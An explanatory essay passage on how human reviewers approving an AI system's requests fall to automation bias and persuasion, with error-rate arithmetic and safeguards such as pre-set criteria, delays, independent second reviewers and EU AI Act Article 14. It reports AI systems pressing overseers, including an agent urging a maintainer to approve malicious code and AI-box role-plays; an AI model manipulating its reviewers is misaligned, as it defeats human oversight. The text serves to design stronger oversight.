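The reviewer can close the chat whenever she likes, unlike a suspect in a police interrogation. This protects her if she feels pressured, but once she is convinced she has no reason to leave. She may also need the system's explanation, because only the system has traced the fault.

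### Authority and stakes

The reviewer expects requests and has a duty to refuse bad ones, so she would probably refuse far more often than the students who handed over their phones. But authority to refuse isn't enough by itself. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command, even though they could reject any command.

Higher stakes may make people more careful, but employers can't easily create that effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

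The consequences of a mistake can also push a reviewer towards approval. If she wrongly refuses the billing system's request, hundreds of customers may lose money over the weekend and her manager will know who blocked the repair, whereas a wrong approval may go unnoticed for months.

### Trained people with wrong advice

Doctors are a useful test of the objection about training, because they have years of it and are responsible for the final decision. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

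Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the course evidently didn't make most of them avoid it.

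The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their accuracy, but wrong advice made it worse than with no AI advice.

Long experience helps more than a short course seems to. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

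| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 residents, also found that a higher level of training strongly protected against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The objection is therefore partly right, because expertise in the subject does protect people, but not enough to assume that an expert will catch a particular error.

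None of these doctors faced an AI system that argued for its suggestion or asked them for permission. The experiments measure how often professionals accept wrong advice, which is closer to persuasion than to compliance. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised studies of AI support for diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live exchanges.

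### Persuading an expert about her own work

AI systems shifted people's views on policy further than champion debaters did. But a reviewer is deciding about a system she knows, and she can look things up. She is probably harder to persuade because of her knowledge, as the experienced radiologists were. However, an AI system that has spent the afternoon processing the error logs may have more information about this particular fault than she does.

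The argument also doesn't depend on AI systems being more persuasive than people. Human fraudsters persuade people to hand over money and passwords without being champion debaters. A reviewer who would give in to a competent human could also give in to an AI system that is no more persuasive. The AI's advantage over people matters mainly because her experience of fending off salespeople may make her overconfident.

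Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI system with misaligned goals could influence the people who audit it, but their experiments didn't test this. They also instructed their systems to persuade, whereas a billing system normally has no such instruction. That difference is only slightly reassuring, because GPT-4 kept defending its answers, without being told to, when the consultants questioned them.

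An employer could limit the system to human message length and speed in an approval chat, since those limits removed the AI's lead over coached debaters. The slowed AI still persuaded people, so this would only reduce the problem. Reviewers who need technical detail would also wait longer for it.

### What the job adds

The fourth premise has the weakest support. Earlier approvals have a modest effect on average, the evidence on rapport is mixed, and in experiments, brief mental effort caused almost no loss of self-control. The best-supported part is that people who watch for rare problems tend to miss them.

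Familiarity can also help, as it did in the quiz experiment, but only if people catch the system making errors fairly often. Long runs of good requests may therefore make an overseer less likely to notice a bad one, even if she never grows fond of the system or tired of the chat.

### Following a machine that is sometimes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can weaken a user's ability to control an AI system. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

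*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments that measured both. In one, 80 students performed a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

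The aid did not report six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 among students who worked without one. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or map. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The aid was right 94% of the time, and they estimated about 82% on average, so overestimating its accuracy doesn't explain why they did this. Those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), and those who felt it relieved them of responsibility tended to follow more (0.66).

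But students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 without it. A company that removed its AI system to avoid automation bias might therefore make more errors. The students were also not trained operators and faced no consequences for mistakes.

In another experiment, 144 students did the task alone or in pairs. Some were told only that they could check the aid's instructions, others were told that they must, and a third group was also told about omission and commission errors. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

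Neither the second person nor the word "Verify" made a detectable difference. Learning about the errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't reduce the number of events they missed. Telling them only that they must check had no clear effect.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared pairs with individuals and showed that having a second person present isn't enough to prevent these errors. The study doesn't rule out that a second reviewer could help, because the two students saw the same displays at the same time and one of them was also solving multiplication problems.

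### People who faced an AI system's requests

There is very little direct evidence about someone guarding against a persistent AI system. In informal role-plays that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002, one person played a confined AI system and another played its gatekeeper, and some gatekeepers agreed by text to release it. During July 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, an AI agent pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, but AISI's *Incident Report* says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

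These cases show that some people give in and others don't, but they can't show how often each happens. The gatekeepers were also arguing with another person rather than an AI.

Trained people who are free to reject a machine's advice often accept bad advice, especially when they can't easily check it. This is enough reason not to let a single approval be the only barrier to an action that would cause serious and irreversible harm. The evidence doesn't justify removing individual judgement from small, reversible decisions, where extra safeguards may be a greater burden than the mistakes.

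### How small error rates add up

Suppose a reviewer has only a 2% chance of wrongly approving each request that she should refuse. That is far better than most people in these experiments managed. If she receives 50 such requests and her decisions are independent, the chance that she approves at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A reviewer who rejects 98% of bad requests will probably approve at least one if she receives 50 of them. To keep the chance of that below 5%, she could wrongly approve only about one bad request in a thousand.

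If one request in 50 is bad, the 50 bad requests would arrive among about 2,500 requests, or five working weeks at 100 a day. The independence assumption also matters. Suppose one reviewer in five gives in 10% of the time and the other four never do. The average is still 2%, but the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer approves at least one of the 50 bad requests falls to about 20%. The expected number of bad approvals is still one per reviewer, but they all come from a fifth of the reviewers. An employer would then gain more from finding those reviewers than from retraining everyone.

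A second reviewer reduces the risk by an amount that depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each wrongly approves a bad request with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that both approve it is:

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each wrongly approve a bad request with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both approve it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). The first term is the chance that both would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the added chance because they tend to be wrong about the same requests. With *p* = 0.1 and no correlation, both approve 1% of bad requests, so the second reviewer prevents 90% of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both approve 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09), so the second reviewer prevents 45% of the first one's errors, and with a correlation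 of 1 she prevents none.

A reviewer can also make mistakes by refusing good requests. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are bad, and that a reviewer refuses 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. She stops 18 bad requests and approves 2, but she also refuses 49 good ones. Most of her 67 refusals are therefore mistakes, even though she is a fairly good judge.

If both reviewers must approve, fewer bad requests get through, but more good ones are rejected. The table assumes that the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and that their errors are equally correlated on good and bad requests.

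| Who must approve | Bad requests approved (of 20) | Good requests refused (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2 | 49 |
| Two reviewers, correlation 0.5 | 1.1 | 72 |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 0.2 | 96 |

With these figures, the second reviewer causes about 26 extra wrongful refusals for every bad approval she prevents, whatever the correlation. Even before counting her time, she is worth having only if a bad approval does at least 26 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A leaked customer database would easily do that much harm, but a badly formatted invoice wouldn't. The company could reduce the wrongful refusals by sending disagreements to someone who checks the facts, instead of treating each one as a refusal.

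An employer can't get these numbers from an ordinary log. If 98% of requests are good, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time, while the careful reviewer above is right about 95% of the time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do scientific research, a record of accepted and rejected results doesn't show whether anyone examined them. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, therefore treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need to be evaluated directly. The billing company would do this by planting requests it knows to be good or bad and counting both kinds of error.

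### Fixing the criteria beforehand

Before anyone talks with the system, the employer could write down the conditions a request must meet. For example, the system might get more than 500 customer records only if a second source confirms the fault. The reviewer would then check whether the request meets those conditions instead of judging how good the system's case sounds.

The closest experimental evidence is a finding by Buçinca and colleagues, described in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), that people overrely on an AI system less when they commit to an answer before seeing its recommendation. They also found that people prefer designs that don't require this, and trust them more. A company that adds this step should therefore expect complaints and attempts to get around it.

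Criteria set in advance can fail when the same person has to apply them under pressure, as happens in aviation. Airlines define what counts as a stable approach to a runway, including speed and rate of descent, and require pilots to abandon the landing if the approach isn't stable. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that pilots abandoned the landing in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the landings they continued ended safely, which probably taught them that they could ignore the rule.

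Software could enforce the billing company's rule so that the reviewer can't waive it in the chat. But rules written in advance won't cover every fault, and if only a senior manager can make exceptions, some urgent repairs will have to wait for that manager.

### Delay and outside checks

A compulsory delay helps mainly by giving someone time to check the system's claims. It also gives the reviewer time to think of objections and ask a colleague. The persuasion itself is unlikely to wear off much during the delay. More than a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so an hour's pause would leave most of it in place.

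Banks delay payments to prevent fraud. Since October 2024, UK law has allowed them to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. The rule's existence doesn't show how much fraud it prevents, and a hold can delay a genuine house purchase. The billing company could keep delays to urgent repairs short by having someone on call to check the system's claims.

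Checking outside the conversation has better support. The review that cites the study of 223 health professionals reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians who had the heart trace in front of them accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of a heart rhythm disorder in a quarter of cases. The tasks and doctors differed from those in the mammogram experiment, but the comparison suggests that people resist better when they can inspect the evidence themselves.

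More information from the system isn't enough to make one person's judgement reliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they used the standard list of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. That added confidence could make a reviewer less willing to look further.

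After the consultants' study, the researchers recommended that employees check facts outside the chat, as Walsh reports. They also suggested "judge agents", AI systems that criticise another system's output. A judge agent would be cheap to run and wouldn't get tired, but if it uses the same model as the billing system, the two systems' errors may be highly correlated.

An outside check takes time and requires a source that the system can't change. If the billing system can edit the schedule the reviewer uses, checking against that schedule proves nothing. Companies face a similar problem when they receive an emailed request to change a supplier's bank details. The standard advice is to call the supplier on a number already on file, not one given in the email.

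### A reviewer who hasn't joined the chat

A second reviewer is most useful if her errors are independent of the first reviewer's. She should therefore receive the request and the evidence, but neither the conversation nor the first reviewer's decision. If she reads the conversation, the same arguments may mislead both reviewers.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) examined this practice on children's wards. Nurses nearly always did the required check, but hardly ever independently, since the second nurse usually knew what the first had concluded. The required checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. This fits both the correlation formula and the flying experiment, though it doesn't prove that independent checks would have worked.

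Two reviewers may also each rely on the other. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as when they worked alone. Holding each reviewer responsible for her own answer might reduce this problem. Using two reviewers also doubles the working time and leads to the extra wrongful refusals shown in the table above.

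### Making refusal the default

The company could make refusing less work than approving. Requests would lapse unless someone approved them, and only approvals would need a short written reason. A tired reviewer would then tend to refuse.

There is some evidence that defaults in medical software affect professionals. Delgado and colleagues (2018) studied two American emergency departments that made ten tablets the default quantity for opioid prescriptions. The share of prescriptions for ten tablets roughly doubled. But doctors who accept a default aren't refusing anyone, and no persuasive system was arguing for a larger quantity.

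This design makes mistakes safer only where doing nothing is safe. If a hospital's AI system reports that a ventilator is failing, letting its request lapse overnight could be fatal. People may also start pasting the same reason into every approval, and then the extra step no longer makes them think.

### Rotating the reviewers

Rotating the people who oversee an AI system ends each person's series of approvals and prevents a long relationship with one system. It should also limit the loss of attention during long monitoring tasks. Airports, for example, regularly rotate the staff who watch X-ray screens.

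US regulators have long advised that bank employees spend at least two consecutive weeks a year away from their duties, because some frauds need the perpetrator's constant attention and are discovered when someone else does the job. Someone filling in for a reviewer could similarly discover that the reviewer had been approving requests without reading them. The advice is based on experience with fraud and isn't evidence that replacements judge individual requests better.

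Some knowledge is lost when a new reviewer takes over. Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a better method for handing patients over between doctors at nine children's hospitals, and medical errors fell by 23%. Ordinary handovers had evidently been causing some of the errors. A new billing reviewer may likewise not know that the narrower searches have already failed.

Rotating reviewers could even help a system that repeats its requests. If each of five reviewers has an independent 10% chance of approving the same bad request, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. New reviewers therefore need a record of earlier refusals, and the system shouldn't be able to reopen a refused request without new evidence.

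### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already treats automation bias as a problem for human oversight. The AI Act's strictest design rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A system that maintains billing software would probably not be high-risk, so the reviewer's employer might have no duty under Article 14.

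The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Article calls automation bias.

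Skitka's experiment gives some support for teaching people about this tendency. But students who had learned about it still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions and missed just as many unreported events. A provider that only warned overseers would leave much of the problem in place. Article 14 also requires measures in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy. These could include delays, outside checks and other role designs, but the article doesn't list them or mention systems that argue with their overseers.

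The Article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes. However, both people may look at the same poor image and know what the system concluded, so they could still make the same mistakes.

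These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that serve as safety components of products.

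Even then, the two-person rule won't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, and a single officer may be the only person who checks it.
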